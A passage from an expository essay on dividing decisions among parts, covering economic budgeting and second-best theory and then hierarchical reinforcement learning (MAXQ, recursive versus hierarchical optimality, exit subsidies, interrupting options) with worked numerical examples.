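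Without a toll, how far the separate choices are from the best plan depends on how much the local objectives leave out. Xu, Bai and colleagues proved an upper bound on this distance that shrinks as the slopes of the local objectives get closer to those of the overall objective. They assume that the slopes change quickly enough away from the best point, since on a nearly flat surface even a small error in slope can shift the choices a long way. A manager who cannot see the members' objectives may still be able to improve them. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes a method in which a leader observes only the choices that the members settle on, builds a model of how they respond, and uses it to adjust their objectives. The method assumes a setting without random events.

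### Dividing a budget in two stages

The company could allot 6.4 hours to one unit and 3.6 to the other instead of setting a price, and let each unit use its hours as it likes. Households similarly budget separate amounts for food, clothing and housing. In *The Empirical Implications of a Utility Tree*, Strotz (1957) asked what a household's preferences must be like for this to work. He assumed that each category has its own utility, which depends only on the goods in that category, and that overall utility depends on the category utilities.

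Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, point out that this procedure involves two problems with different solutions. One is how to spend an allotment after receiving it. Someone with 200 to spend on clothes can do this knowing only the prices of clothes if the household's preferences among sets of clothes don't depend on what else it buys. Economists call this property weak separability, and Terence Gorman proved that it is necessary and sufficient for this. It is weaker than additivity because it lets the value of an extra shirt depend on what the household eats, as long as the ranking of sets of clothes stays the same.

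The condition fails when the best choice of clothes depends on the house. If the heating is poor, a coat may be better than two shirts, while in a warm house the shirts may be better. Blackorby and colleagues use warmth in a more elaborate example, in which housing affects which clothes are best but clothes do not affect which kind of housing is best. The household can then let the housing buyer work alone, but the clothes buyer needs to know about the housing decision.

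The other problem is how to set the allotments. A household that knows every price can always work them out, but may have to solve most of the full problem to do so. A single price for each category would make this much easier. Suppose the utility of food is the square root of the number of loaves multiplied by the number of cheeses. If loaves cost 1 and cheeses 4, a food budget of 16 is best spent on 8 loaves and 2 cheeses, which gives a utility of 4. If both cost 2, the best purchase is 4 of each, and the utility is again 4. Food costs 4 per unit of utility in both cases, and the person setting the food budget needs only this number.

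This works because a household with this utility buys bread and cheese in the same proportion whatever its budget. If it bought only bread when poor and mostly cheese when rich, the cost of another unit of food utility would depend on how much it was already spending. Gorman showed that, when preferences are weakly separable, a single price for each category is enough only if the mix within each category stays the same at every budget, or if the category utilities add up and meet a further technical restriction. Many household budgets would meet neither condition, so dividing income by category prices is often only an approximation.

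Purchase records can provide evidence against weak separability. Quah's *A test for weakly separable preferences* (2014) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite record of prices and purchases to be consistent with it. Savage had no comparable test for his condition on small worlds. Passing Quah's test doesn't prove that a household's preferences are weakly separable, since later purchases might be inconsistent with weak separability.

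### How much weak coupling costs

Since few real problems meet any of these conditions exactly, it matters how costly small violations are. In the advertising example, let the overlap be e × ab instead of ab. Departments that ignore it still choose 3 hours each, while the best joint choice is 6/(2 + e) hours each. The loss from ignoring the coupling is

9e² / (2 + e)

When the coupling e is 1, the company loses 3 out of a possible 12. When e is 0.1, it loses about 0.04 out of 17.1. Making the coupling ten times weaker makes the loss about seventy times smaller, because a small error in the choices hardly changes the value of a smooth objective near its maximum.

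A cruder guarantee holds even with kinks and indivisible choices. If the effects that people ignore can never raise or lower the total by more than d, the plan they reach by choosing separately falls short of the best plan by at most 2d. At worst, those effects lower the value of the chosen plan by d and would have raised the value of the best plan by d.

But weak links can add up. Suppose eleven departments advertise and every pair has an overlap of 0.1, so each department has ten weak links. If all of them ignore the overlaps and choose 3 hours, the company earns 4.5 per department instead of 6. It loses a quarter of what it could earn, the same share as with two departments when e is 1. Someone who checked only one pair at a time would probably conclude that the departments could choose separately.

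Simon described near-decomposability with a table showing how strongly each pair of elements is linked. If one can arrange the elements so that the large numbers fall into blocks, with only small numbers outside them, the blocks are natural parts to treat separately. How many systems qualify depends on how good an approximation one wants. Simon thought that economies came close, since the price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods. He made an exception for consumers, because their spending is strongly linked to most industries. A company with one department linked that strongly to most of the others should not expect to plan the others separately from it.

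In Simon's insulated building, one temperature reading per room was enough over the longer run. The eleven departments can simplify in the same way, because each needs only the total hours of the other ten to choose its best response. Circulating that total takes much less work than having every department study every other, and the departments recover the full 6 each if they adjust to it gradually.

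### Improving one part while another stays wrong

When one part of a plan can't be fixed, moving another part to its ideal setting can make the whole worse. In the original advertising example, the best plan is 2 hours for each department. Suppose a contract commits the second department to 4 hours, and the first responds by cutting its hours to 1. The company then earns 9. If the first department returns to the 2 hours in the best plan, earnings fall to 8.

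In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one condition for the overall optimum can't be met, the best remaining plan may depart from the other conditions too. This is called the theorem of the second best. Economists often illustrate it with a monopolist that pollutes. It produces too little because it has no competitors and too much because it does not pay for the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly removes the first distortion, but the harm from the extra pollution may outweigh the benefit of the extra output. The mathematics also applies outside markets, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it to the choice of moral and political principles.

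The theorem does not imply that partial improvements are usually harmful. As *Theory of Second Best* explains, their effects depend on how closely the distortion is connected with the rest of the economy. If the two departments reached entirely different customers, the first should advertise for 3 hours whatever the second did, so correcting the first department's hours would always help.

Economists disagree about what to do when they know that distortions exist but can't work out the best response to them. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that under quite general conditions one should then meet each ideal condition wherever possible. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this and stresses that the effect of any one policy varies with its context. The advertising example suggests that Ng's advice suits errors that are as likely to go one way as the other. The first department's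 best choice is 3 hours minus half of what it expects the second to do. If the second is equally likely to advertise for 1 hour or 3, the expected figure is 2, and the first department should choose its ideal of 2 hours. If the second is known to advertise too much and averages 3 hours, the first should choose 1.5. People often do know the direction of a distortion. A monopolist's prices, for example, are seldom too low.

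An analyst can often estimate the effects on the other parts directly. According to *Second‐Best Theory* (2017), the economist Arnold Harberger's approach to welfare economics brought second-best reasoning into cost–benefit analysis, which governments use to evaluate public programmes. The analyst adds up a project's direct benefits and its effects in markets that are already distorted. The consultant could have done the same for the first department's extra hour, which adds 3 to what the department's own advertising earns but 4 to the overlap with the second department's campaign.

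## Subtask policies that ignore what comes next

The two advertising departments worked at the same time, but when the parts of a task follow one another, the way an agent finishes one part also determines where the next part starts. *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a driver who passes a petrol station on her way to a shop. She has enough petrol to reach the shop, so stopping would only delay her arrival. But if she drives past, she will not have enough to reach a station on the way home. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, have defined this kind of conflict precisely and tried several ways to correct it.

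### A taxi and its subtasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience how to act. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, which may be negative. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest value.

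*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses a taxi as its main example. The taxi moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of which are marked. The passenger's starting point and destination are both marked squares, possibly the same one. The taxi can move in four directions, pick the passenger up or put the passenger down. Each action has a reward of −1, a delivery adds 20, and trying to pick up or put down in the wrong place has a reward of −10. If the passenger is one move away and the destination is seven moves beyond that, the best policy takes ten actions, including the pickup and the putdown, so the value of the starting state is 20 − 10 = 10.

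Even this small problem has 500 states, because the taxi can be in 25 places, the passenger in 5 (counting the taxi) and the destination in 4. An agent that learns a separate number for each of the six actions in each state has to learn 3,000 numbers.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning tries to reduce this work by dividing the task. In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, a programmer defines the subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. The taxi task consists of getting the passenger and delivering the passenger, and both use a smaller subtask, driving to a given square. For each subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends and which actions or smaller subtasks it can use. If a subtask can end in several ways, the programmer can also assign each ending a number for how desirable it is. Dietterich calls these numbers pseudo-rewards, because they guide the learning of the subtask's policy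 but do not count towards the reward the agent earns.

### Where a subtask stops counting

MAXQ also divides the value of a choice. Suppose that an agent working on one task is considering a smaller subtask. Then

value of the choice = reward while the subtask runs + reward from then until the larger task ends

Dietterich calls the second part the completion function. One can divide the first part again in the same way, down to single actions. For the taxi one move from its passenger, the result is

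−1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10

The first −1 is the reward for the move, and the 0 is for the rest of the drive. The second −1 is for the pickup, which completes the subtask of getting the passenger. The 12 is the reward of 20 for the delivery, minus 1 for each of the eight actions still needed to make it.

This accounting is exact, but the agent uses different parts of it at different levels. It uses the 12 when choosing between getting and delivering the passenger. When choosing moves within the subtask of getting the passenger, it counts only the rewards up to the end of that subtask, so it ignores the 12. This does no harm in the taxi task, because the subtask ends with the passenger aboard at the same square whatever route the taxi takes, so the rest of the task is worth 12 on every route.

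Dietterich thought that earlier researchers had overlooked the danger because they worked with subtasks that could end in only one state. His example of a subtask that can end in several states is buying milk. The nearest shop is the best place to buy milk, but someone who also needs camera film may do better to buy both at a more distant shop.

### Three standards for a policy

A globally optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward of any policy. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward among the policies that the division into subtasks allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own objective, given the policies of the subtasks below it. That objective is the reward the agent earns while the subtask runs, plus any pseudo-reward for how it ends.

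Dietterich illustrates the difference between these standards with a robot that starts in one room and must reach a goal in the next. Two doors connect the rooms, and each step gives a reward of −1. The programmer defines two subtasks, leaving the first room and then going to the goal, and gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0. Suppose the distances are as follows.

| Route | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
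|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far door | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The best policy for leaving the room takes the near door, which is 3 steps away, rather than the far door, which is 5. From the near door, the best policy for reaching the goal takes 10 more steps, so the recursively optimal policy takes 13 in total. The hierarchically optimal policy uses the same two subtasks but sends the robot through the far door, and it reaches the goal in 9 steps.

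Ana and Ben's modules were stuck because neither of them could improve the program alone. But the robot would do better if it changed only its policy for leaving the room. It keeps the worse policy because it evaluates that policy by the number of steps to a door, regardless of which door it reaches.

The far door saves 6 steps later on, so the near door is still the right choice from any square more than 6 steps closer to it than to the far door. In Dietterich's maze, too, the two standards disagree only in some squares. The robot's average loss therefore depends on where it usually starts.

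Now suppose the first room also has a hatch through which the robot could reach the goal in 7 steps, but the programmer did not include opening it among the actions for leaving the room. The globally optimal policy takes 7 steps, but the hierarchically optimal one still takes 9, because no policy built from these subtasks can use the hatch. To fix this, the programmer would have to change the subtasks, since a better learning method would not help.

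A poor division of the task can even close the gap between recursive and hierarchical optimality. *Suboptimality in Hierarchical RL* (Zhang, 2013), a set of teaching slides on this maze, adds a landmark at the worse door and requires the robot to leave that way. With the distances above, every policy that obeyed this rule would take at least 13 steps. The recursively optimal policy would then also be hierarchically optimal, but the robot would arrive no sooner. We therefore learn little from hearing that a system is hierarchically optimal unless we also know which policies the hierarchy rules out.

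### What an agent gains by not looking ahead

Dietterich knew how to build a version of MAXQ that would find hierarchically optimal policies, but he chose the weaker standard, mainly so that an agent could learn each subtask without reference to the larger task. Once the taxi has learned to drive to a given square, it can use the same policy to fetch a passenger and to deliver one. If the best way to drive depended on what came afterwards, the taxi might need a separate policy for each purpose.

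The other advantage is that the agent can ignore most of the state. Dietterich points out in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a person walking from the bedroom to the kitchen does not need to think about where the car is. He gives five conditions under which an agent can leave information out and still learn the recursively optimal policy.

| Condition | What the agent can leave out | Example from the taxi task |
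|---|---|---|
| Subtask irrelevance | Facts that affect neither the rewards within a subtask nor the way the relevant facts change | The passenger's destination, when the taxi is driving to a given square |
| Leaf irrelevance | Facts that do not affect the expected reward of a single action | All facts about the state, for a move, since every move costs 1 |
| Result distribution irrelevance | Facts that do not affect where a smaller subtask is likely to end | The taxi's starting square, since it always finishes getting the passenger at the passenger's square |
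| Termination | The completion function, if the end of the smaller subtask always ends the larger one | Whatever follows the delivery, since the delivery ends the whole task |
| Shielding | States in which a subtask cannot run because it, or a task above it, has already ended | Delivering the passenger when there is nobody in the taxi |

Result distribution irrelevance is rarely useful if the agent discounts rewards, valuing them less the later they arrive. The taxi's starting square then matters, because a longer drive to the passenger delays the reward of 20 for the delivery.

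With all five conditions in use, MAXQ needs 632 numbers for the taxi task, compared with 3,000 for an agent that does not divide the task. Without the conditions it needs 14,000, because each subtask then has its own set of numbers for states described in full detail. In Dietterich's experiments with a less predictable taxi and with a navigation task, MAXQ learned much faster than the undivided method when it could leave information out, and more slowly when it could not. Dividing the task therefore sped up learning in these tasks by letting the agent ignore information.

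These conditions are safe only for someone who accepts recursive optimality. Schultink and colleagues show how it differs from hierarchical optimality with a vehicle that has to cross two rooms and can refuel only in the first. The vehicle starts with 5 units of fuel and uses one per move, and moving with an empty tank reduces the reward by an extra 10. Under the recursively optimal policy, the vehicle leaves the first room without refuelling, because it runs out of fuel only in the second room, and it ends with a total reward of −50. Under the hierarchically optimal policy, it refuels before leaving, uses a different door and earns 3. An agent can ignore the fuel gauge and still be recursively optimal, so a check for irrelevant information can wrongly rule out the fuel level and lead to this loss.

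### Telling the agent what each exit is worth

In the two-door room, the programmer could correct the subtask by giving the near door a pseudo-reward of −10 and the far door one of −4, which are the costs of the remaining journey. The robot would then compare −3 − 10 = −13 with −5 − 4 = −9 and choose the far door. Only the difference between the two pseudo-rewards matters, so a bonus of 6 for the far door would work too. A bonus of 3 would be enough from this starting square, but the robot would choose the wrong door from a square 4 steps closer to the near door than to the far one.

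To set these numbers, the programmer has to know what the rest of the task is worth from each exit, and the task was divided largely to avoid working that out. Bad guesses can also be worse than none. Suppose going through the far door reduced the robot's reward by an extra 100, and the programmer, unaware of this, had put a penalty of 1,000 on the near door. The robot would take the far door and receive a total reward of −109, when the near door would have given it −13. Dietterich uses a similar case to show that poorly chosen pseudo-rewards can make a recursively optimal policy worse than the hierarchically optimal one by any amount.

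Mistakes in defining when a subtask ends can be just as serious. Dietterich imagines that the robot can move back towards the first room, and that the second subtask ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room, which it then has to leave again. It can repeat this forever, completing every subtask without reaching the goal. In his experiments, Dietterich avoided such problems with a simple rule: unwanted endings received a large penalty, such as −100, and acceptable ones received 0. This worked very well on the problems he tried, but it does not distinguish one acceptable door from another.

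A program can also work out the exit values itself. In a method that Dietterich credits to Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin, the program starts with guesses, finds the recursively optimal policy, calculates each exit's value under that policy, and repeats with the new values. If it started with 0 for both doors, the robot would choose the near door in the first round. The program would then find that the doors were worth −10 and −4, and the robot would switch to the other door in the second round. Dean and Lin proved that their procedure reaches a hierarchically optimal policy. But it has to solve the divided problem several times, which is not always faster than solving the undivided problem once.

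Another possibility is to prepare policies in advance for many different sets of exit values and pick the right one when needed. Lane and Kaelbling (2001) point out that exact versions of this approach must, in the worst case, store exponentially more policies as the number of exit states grows. They deliberately gave up optimality in their own method.

### Learning the value of what follows

Programmers can avoid guessing if the agent learns the value of each exit along with everything else. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a method that does this and still lets the agent leave out a good deal of information. It adds a third term to Dietterich's two, the expected reward after the current subtask ends. For the robot's first step, the three terms are

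towards the near door: −1 − 2 − 10 = −13

towards the far door: −1 − 4 − 4 = −9

The agent now takes the whole journey into account in every step, so it can find the hierarchically optimal policy.

The drawback is that the third term can depend on almost anything. For a taxi that serves one passenger after another, it includes the fares of all future passengers. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012; first published in 2006) explain in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* that an agent may choose badly if it ignores what follows, but if it tries to learn what follows, the number of values it needs may grow exponentially with the number of facts in the state.

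They reduce this burden by having the agent learn where each subtask is likely to end, which is often simple. When a larger task starts a smaller one, the program passes down the value of each possible ending. The agent then combines these values with what it has learned about where its choices lead.

Much of the information about endings is also unnecessary. Marthi and colleagues mention a taxi driver who owns shares. The stock market affects how well off she will be after the current trip, but her choice of route doesn't affect the stock market, so she can ignore it while driving. Similarly, a fuel surcharge on every parcel made no difference to the warehouse's choice of box. The agent needs exit values only for things that matter to the larger task and that choices within the subtask can change. By this rule, Dietterich's taxi could safely ignore what followed a drive because every route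 ended in the same state. Once the problem includes fuel, different routes leave different amounts in the tank, so the exit values must account for it.

An agent can sometimes account for what comes next using only one or two facts. If traffic changes by the minute, a longer trip changes the traffic a taxi faces afterwards only because it ends later. An agent choosing a passenger therefore needs to know only the value of finishing at each time and place, which the larger task can supply. Other cases are harder to simplify. Suppose a generous passenger lives in the mountains, where the taxi may fall off a cliff, and a stingy one lives on the plain. The better choice depends on how much the taxi would earn in the rest of its career, because a fall would end it.

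Marthi and colleagues compared methods on a grid of 36 squares with two waiting passengers, which gives 15,552 states. The recursively optimal policy was only slightly worse than the others. Its taxi carried generous passengers to remote places too often because the choice of passenger took account of the fare but not the long drive to the next passenger. They averaged their results over only ten runs and designed the later examples to suit each simplification in turn, so the experiments show that the simplifications can work, but not how often real tasks permit them.

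### Paying for a better ending

Schultink and colleagues replace the shared information with payments, in a method they call Economic Hierarchical Q-learning, or EHQ. Each task has its own agent, and an agent that hands over a subtask (the parent) pays a subsidy to the agent that carries it out (the child). The subsidy depends on the state in which the child finishes:

subsidy for an exit = value of that exit to the parent − value of the worst exit to the parent

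The near door is worth −10 to the robot's parent agent and the far door −4, so the parent gives the child no bonus for the near door and a bonus of 6 for the far one. The child's expected return is then −3 for the near door and −5 + 6 = 1 for the far door, so it chooses the far one without needing any information about the goal in the next room. The bonus works like the toll on the shippers' main road, except that the parent has to learn the right amount from experience.

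The child also pays the parent for the right to carry out the subtask. It bids everything it expects to earn, which is 1, so it ends with −5 + 6 − 1 = 0. The parent receives 1, pays 6 and has 4 more steps to take, for a total of −9, which is the value of the whole route. The payments change what the child chooses, but they only move reward between the parent and the child.

Schultink and colleagues tested EHQ on the vehicle that has to refuel. EHQ reached the hierarchically optimal policy, as did a method that did not divide the task, while MAXQ reached only the recursively optimal one. The subsidies did not settle at exactly the right amounts, but they were close enough to make the child refuel. Calculating subsidies only for the exits that the child could reach, 12 out of 72, also helped.

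The test had only 144 states. In a taxi task with fuel and 5,500 states, EHQ did not do significantly better than MAXQ, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of optimal policy hardly differed there. They also believed that EHQ learned more slowly in the taxi tasks, partly because the subsidies keep changing while the agents are learning how to respond to them. They did not prove that EHQ always finds a hierarchically optimal policy. Although they describe EHQ as an economy, each subtask had only one agent, which they programmed to bid its true value. Competing agents might have had reason to bid less.

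### How large the gap can be

In *Hierarchical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan (2007) compared the two standards directly. In their simpler task, a driverless factory vehicle collects parts from two machines and takes them through one of two doors to their destinations. The reward is 20 for delivering a part from the first machine, 1 for delivering one from the second, and −1 for every other action. The vehicle can be in any of 26 locations and can carry nothing or either part, which gives 78 states.

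The hierarchically optimal policy always sends the vehicle to the first machine, while the recursively optimal policy alternates between the two. Under the recursively optimal policy, the vehicle chooses a machine within a subtask that ends when it arrives, so the reward for the later delivery does not affect its choice. If all trips took equally long, alternating would earn 21 for every two deliveries, compared with 40 for always serving the first machine.

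The researchers ran five learning methods 20 times each and measured the reward-weighted number of deliveries in 250 steps. The two methods that took account of rewards after a subtask found the better policy, while the other three found only the recursively optimal one. The two successful methods took longer to reach their better results because they had more numbers to learn.

Their larger task had three workstations, a warehouse and 1,347,192 states, and they divided it so that the hierarchically optimal and recursively optimal policies were the same. All four hierarchical methods reached the same performance in fewer than 100,000 steps, while a method that did not divide the task needed more than two million. The methods that aimed for hierarchical optimality again learned more slowly than those that aimed for recursive optimality, but this time they performed no better. Looking beyond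 the subtask justified the extra learning only in the small task, so a designer has to judge whether the ways a subtask can end differ enough to matter.

Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan also found a limit to the reuse that makes recursive optimality attractive. If an agent maximises its average reward per step within a subtask, the best policy can depend on where the subtask usually starts, which depends on the policies of the tasks above it. A policy learned in one setting may therefore not be the best in another, even by the subtask's own measure. They show that this problem disappears if the tasks above cannot affect where the subtask starts, for example because it always starts in the same state.

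### When the agent chooses its own subgoals

A person wrote the subtasks in the systems described so far, but many recent systems learn them. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a high-level policy picks an intermediate state to aim for and a low-level policy chooses the actions to get there. Learning the subtasks saves the programmer some work, but it does not settle which subtasks are good. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that it is still unclear what counts as good structure or which problems benefit from finding it.

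The old gap can persist in these systems, depending on how they reward the end of a subtask. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) describes two common choices. In one, the agent receives the parent task's value for the state in which the subtask ends, which is the correction the two-door robot needed. In the other, which suits subtasks defined by a goal, the final reward can be zero.

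Assigning zero value to what follows a subtask is harmless if the subgoal specifies everything that matters later, since the subtask can then succeed in only one way, but it is risky if the subgoal specifies only part of the state. A robot whose subgoal is a place in the next room gets the same credit for arriving with a flat battery as with a full one, unless its reward also accounts for the battery.

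When subgoals are precise, the difficulty moves to the policy that chooses them. According to *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), when the high-level policy picks a wrong subgoal, the low-level policy pursues it without regard to the final goal and may choose worse actions. This resembles the robot's trip through the near door, but the cause is partly different. The robot's subtask was sensible but could end in better or worse ways, whereas here the subgoal itself may be a mistake. Better exit values would therefore help the robot but not an agent pursuing the wrong subgoal.

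Researchers still use learned subgoals because they often work well. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) reports that several methods of this kind significantly outperform flat policies, which choose actions without subgoals. But flat policies have trouble with distant goals, because good and bad actions then differ so little in estimated value that small errors can hide the difference. A hierarchical policy can therefore beat a flat one and still be well short of the best possible policy, so the comparison does not measure how much hierarchical methods lose by ignoring what follows a subtask.

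*Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* tries to combine the strengths of both. It uses policies for reaching nearby subgoals to train a single policy that aims directly at the final goal. If the agent can observe the full state, such a policy can in principle be globally optimal, because no division into subtasks constrains it.

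## Staying with a subtask after it has stopped being the best choice

An agent that divides a task into subtasks has to decide when to give one up as well as which to start. Suppose the two-door robot treats each door as a separate subtask. It knows what lies beyond both doors and correctly heads for the far one, which is 5 steps away and 4 steps from the goal. After it has taken 2 steps, somebody pushes a crate in front of that door, and moving the crate will take 12 steps. The robot now needs 3 + 12 + 4 = 19 more steps if it carries on, but at most 5 + 10 = 15 if it turns back to the near door. A robot that always finishes what it starts will take at least 4 extra steps. A better pseudo-reward would not have helped, because the robot already knew what each exit was worth and chose correctly at the start.

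### Switching whenever something else is worth more

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, studied what happens if an agent may switch partway through. They describe a subtask as an option, which consists of the states in which it can start, a policy, and a rule for when it ends. Let Q(s, o) be the total reward the agent can expect in state s if it continues with option o to the end and then chooses further options as usual. Let V(s) be what it can expect if it chooses afresh in s. The agent drops its current option whenever

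Q(s, o) < V(s)

Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent following this rule can expect at least as much reward from every state as one that finishes every option, and strictly more from any state where it might later use the rule.

To see why, suppose an agent switches once and finishes every option after that. Switching raises its value from Q(s, o) to V(s). The same reasoning applies to each later opportunity to switch.

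The theorem takes the options' policies as given. It requires Q and V to be correct and to measure the overall reward, and switching must carry no penalty. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the result to agents that maximise their average reward per step.

The rule can help even when nothing unexpected happens. In one of the 1999 examples, an agent crosses an open space using seven landmarks, and each option takes it straight to one of them. If it goes all the way to each landmark, it needs 600 steps. With the switching rule, it cuts corners and needs 474, while the best path takes 425. The rule adds little calculation because the agent already has the values it needs. Dietterich also found that agents trained with MAXQ did better when they could leave subtasks unfinished.

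Once an agent starts switching, the values of its options change, so further switches may become worthwhile. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2014) proved in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options* that repeating the procedure leads to the best result possible without changing anything about the given options except when they end. However, the options tend to become shorter with each repetition, which slows planning.

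### Two losses in one small grid

Liu and Jing point out that hierarchical methods usually use one rule to determine both when the agent may choose again and when a subtask's objective ends, and so which rewards count towards it. A method can separate the two. For example, a robot can reconsider at every step whether to pursue "reach the far door", while the objective itself still ends at the door.

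Liu and Jing use this distinction to define two losses for an agent that learned to choose among subtasks on the assumption that it would finish each one. Execution suboptimality is what the agent may lose by finishing a subtask when it could reconsider at every step. Policy suboptimality is what it may still lose when it does reconsider at every step, because it learned its choices under that assumption.

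Their example is a corridor that runs around a solid block. Each square has two coordinates, its distance from the left edge and its distance from the bottom. The robot starts at (4, 0) and must reach the top left corner, (0, 8), with a reward of −1 per step. Each subtask is to reach a square exactly 5 steps away, so the robot always has two to choose from, one in each direction. Two corners can make it jump:

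- At the bottom left corner, (0, 0), it has a 50% chance of landing two squares further on, at (0, 2).
- At the bottom right corner, (5, 0), it has a 50% chance of landing at the top right corner, (5, 8), which is only 5 steps from the goal.

Suppose the robot has to finish every subtask. If it goes left, its first subtask is to reach (0, 1). Without a jump, it gets there in 5 steps. With a jump, it lands at (0, 2) after 4 steps and has to walk back 1. Either way, it then needs 7 more steps, for a total of 12. If it goes right, its first subtask is to reach (5, 4), which also takes 5 steps without a jump. With a jump, it lands at (5, 8) after 1 step and has to walk back 4. It then needs 9 more steps, for a total of 14. The best policy is therefore to go left.

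If the robot keeps this policy but can reconsider at every step, it still goes left. After a jump, however, it continues from (0, 2) and finishes in 10 steps, so it takes 11 steps on average.

A robot that learns which choices are best when it can constantly reconsider them goes right instead. It reaches the corner in 1 step, and if it doesn't jump, it steps up one square and back down to try again. On average it makes one such detour, which adds 2 steps. After the jump it needs 5 more, for an average of 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps.

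| What the robot learned to do | Expected reward if it finishes subtasks | Expected reward if it reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Choose subtasks that it will finish | −12 | −11 |
| Choose subtasks that it can drop at any step | −14 | −8 |

The execution loss is 1 and the policy loss is 3. The policy for constant reconsideration does worst when the robot has to finish subtasks, because the only reason to go right is the jump. If the robot then has to walk back to (5, 4), the jump saves nothing and the robot has taken the longer route.

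Letting the robot reconsider gains 1 and retraining alone loses 2, but doing both gains 4. As with Ana and Ben's modules, testing each change separately would not show how well they work together, so someone who tried one change at a time might miss most of the improvement.

The losses also depend on how often the jumps happen. If each corner worked only a quarter of the time, going right and trying repeatedly would take 12 steps on average, while going left would take 11.5. The robot should then go left under either arrangement. The policy loss would disappear, and the execution loss would be half a step.

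### When choosing again can do harm

Liu and Jing also prove a theorem about reconsidering the choice of subtask at every step. It applies to one task in a hierarchy when the policies of all the others are fixed and the task's choices among subtasks are optimal for some way of executing them. Reconsidering at every step then does at least as well by that task's objective if there are only two levels of choice, with the task selecting subtasks and the subtasks selecting actions, or if the task can directly select anything that the tasks below it can select. The proof also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the task always has some chance of ending.

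With two levels, the agent can always reselect its current subtask, so letting it choose again doesn't remove any options. This may not be true with more levels, and Liu and Jing give a counterexample in which subtasks have different rewards.

In an invented example, a household robot chooses between cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom. Within the kitchen, a separate policy with its own objective chooses between washing the dishes and wiping the table. The robot is halfway through the dishes when somebody spills juice. To the household, finishing the dishes is worth 8, wiping the table is worth 3, and cleaning the bedroom is worth 2, but the kitchen policy's objective now ranks the table first.

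If the robot finishes the dishes, the household gets 8. If it goes back to the top level, its best choice is still the kitchen, but the kitchen policy now sends it to the table and the household gets 3. The top level has no way to select the dishes directly. Finishing the dishes therefore limits the harm from the kitchen's bad local objective, so the household should correct that objective before letting the robot reconsider more often.

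### How much agents lose in practice

Liu and Jing tested these ideas in a maze of four rooms with option-critic, a method that learns both the options and when to end them. In one version, random events replaced the agent's move with a step to a random neighbouring square. In the other, they moved the agent to a random square anywhere in the maze. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal for agents with eight options. The agents in the last column finished each subtask while gathering experience, but learned what each choice would be worth if they could reconsider at every step.

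| Random event | Chance per move | Finishes subtasks | Same policy, reconsiders | Learned to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour | 1/6 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Random neighbour | 1/3 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Random neighbour | 1/2 | 47.8 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Anywhere in the maze | 1/6 | 86.2 | 68.5 | 45.1 |
| Anywhere in the maze | 1/3 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |
| Anywhere in the maze | 1/2 | 144.6 | 126.1 | 89.2 |

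Reconsidering reduced the average number of steps in all six of these settings and in six more with four options. When the agent could land anywhere, the additional saving from retraining grew with the chance of an event, from 23.4 to 36.9 steps with eight options and from 18.6 to 48.5 with four. The saving did not grow steadily when the agent instead slipped to a neighbouring square. This may be because a short slip seldom changes which subtask is best, while landing in another room often does.

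The four-option results varied widely between trained policies. Liu and Jing also stopped training after a fixed number of attempts, so the savings from retraining may partly reflect faster learning and do not measure the policy loss exactly.

In one simulation, a four-legged robot had a 10% chance every ten steps of being moved to a random place. Reconsidering its subtask raised its success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%. Without the random moves, the rate rose only from 91.7% to 94.0%. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern, with considerable gains in two noisy environments and a benefit in only some of the predictable ones. Committing to a subtask therefore often does little harm in predictable surroundings, but the landmark example shows that it can still do harm there if the subtasks end in inconvenient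 places.

### Reasons to finish anyway

Committing to a subtask is most useful while an agent is learning. A robot that picks a new direction at random after every step tends to stay near where it started, while one that commits to crossing a room reaches places it has not seen. Sutton and colleagues found that agents with longer options reached the goal in their four-room maze much sooner, even on the first attempt. Liu and Jing's agents learned less well when they reconsidered at every step from the beginning of training. *Learning to Interrupt* (2018) found that an agent that could not interrupt its subtasks did well early in training but worse by the end. An agent can get the benefits of both committing and reconsidering if it finishes subtasks while it gathers experience and reconsiders them once it uses what it has learned.

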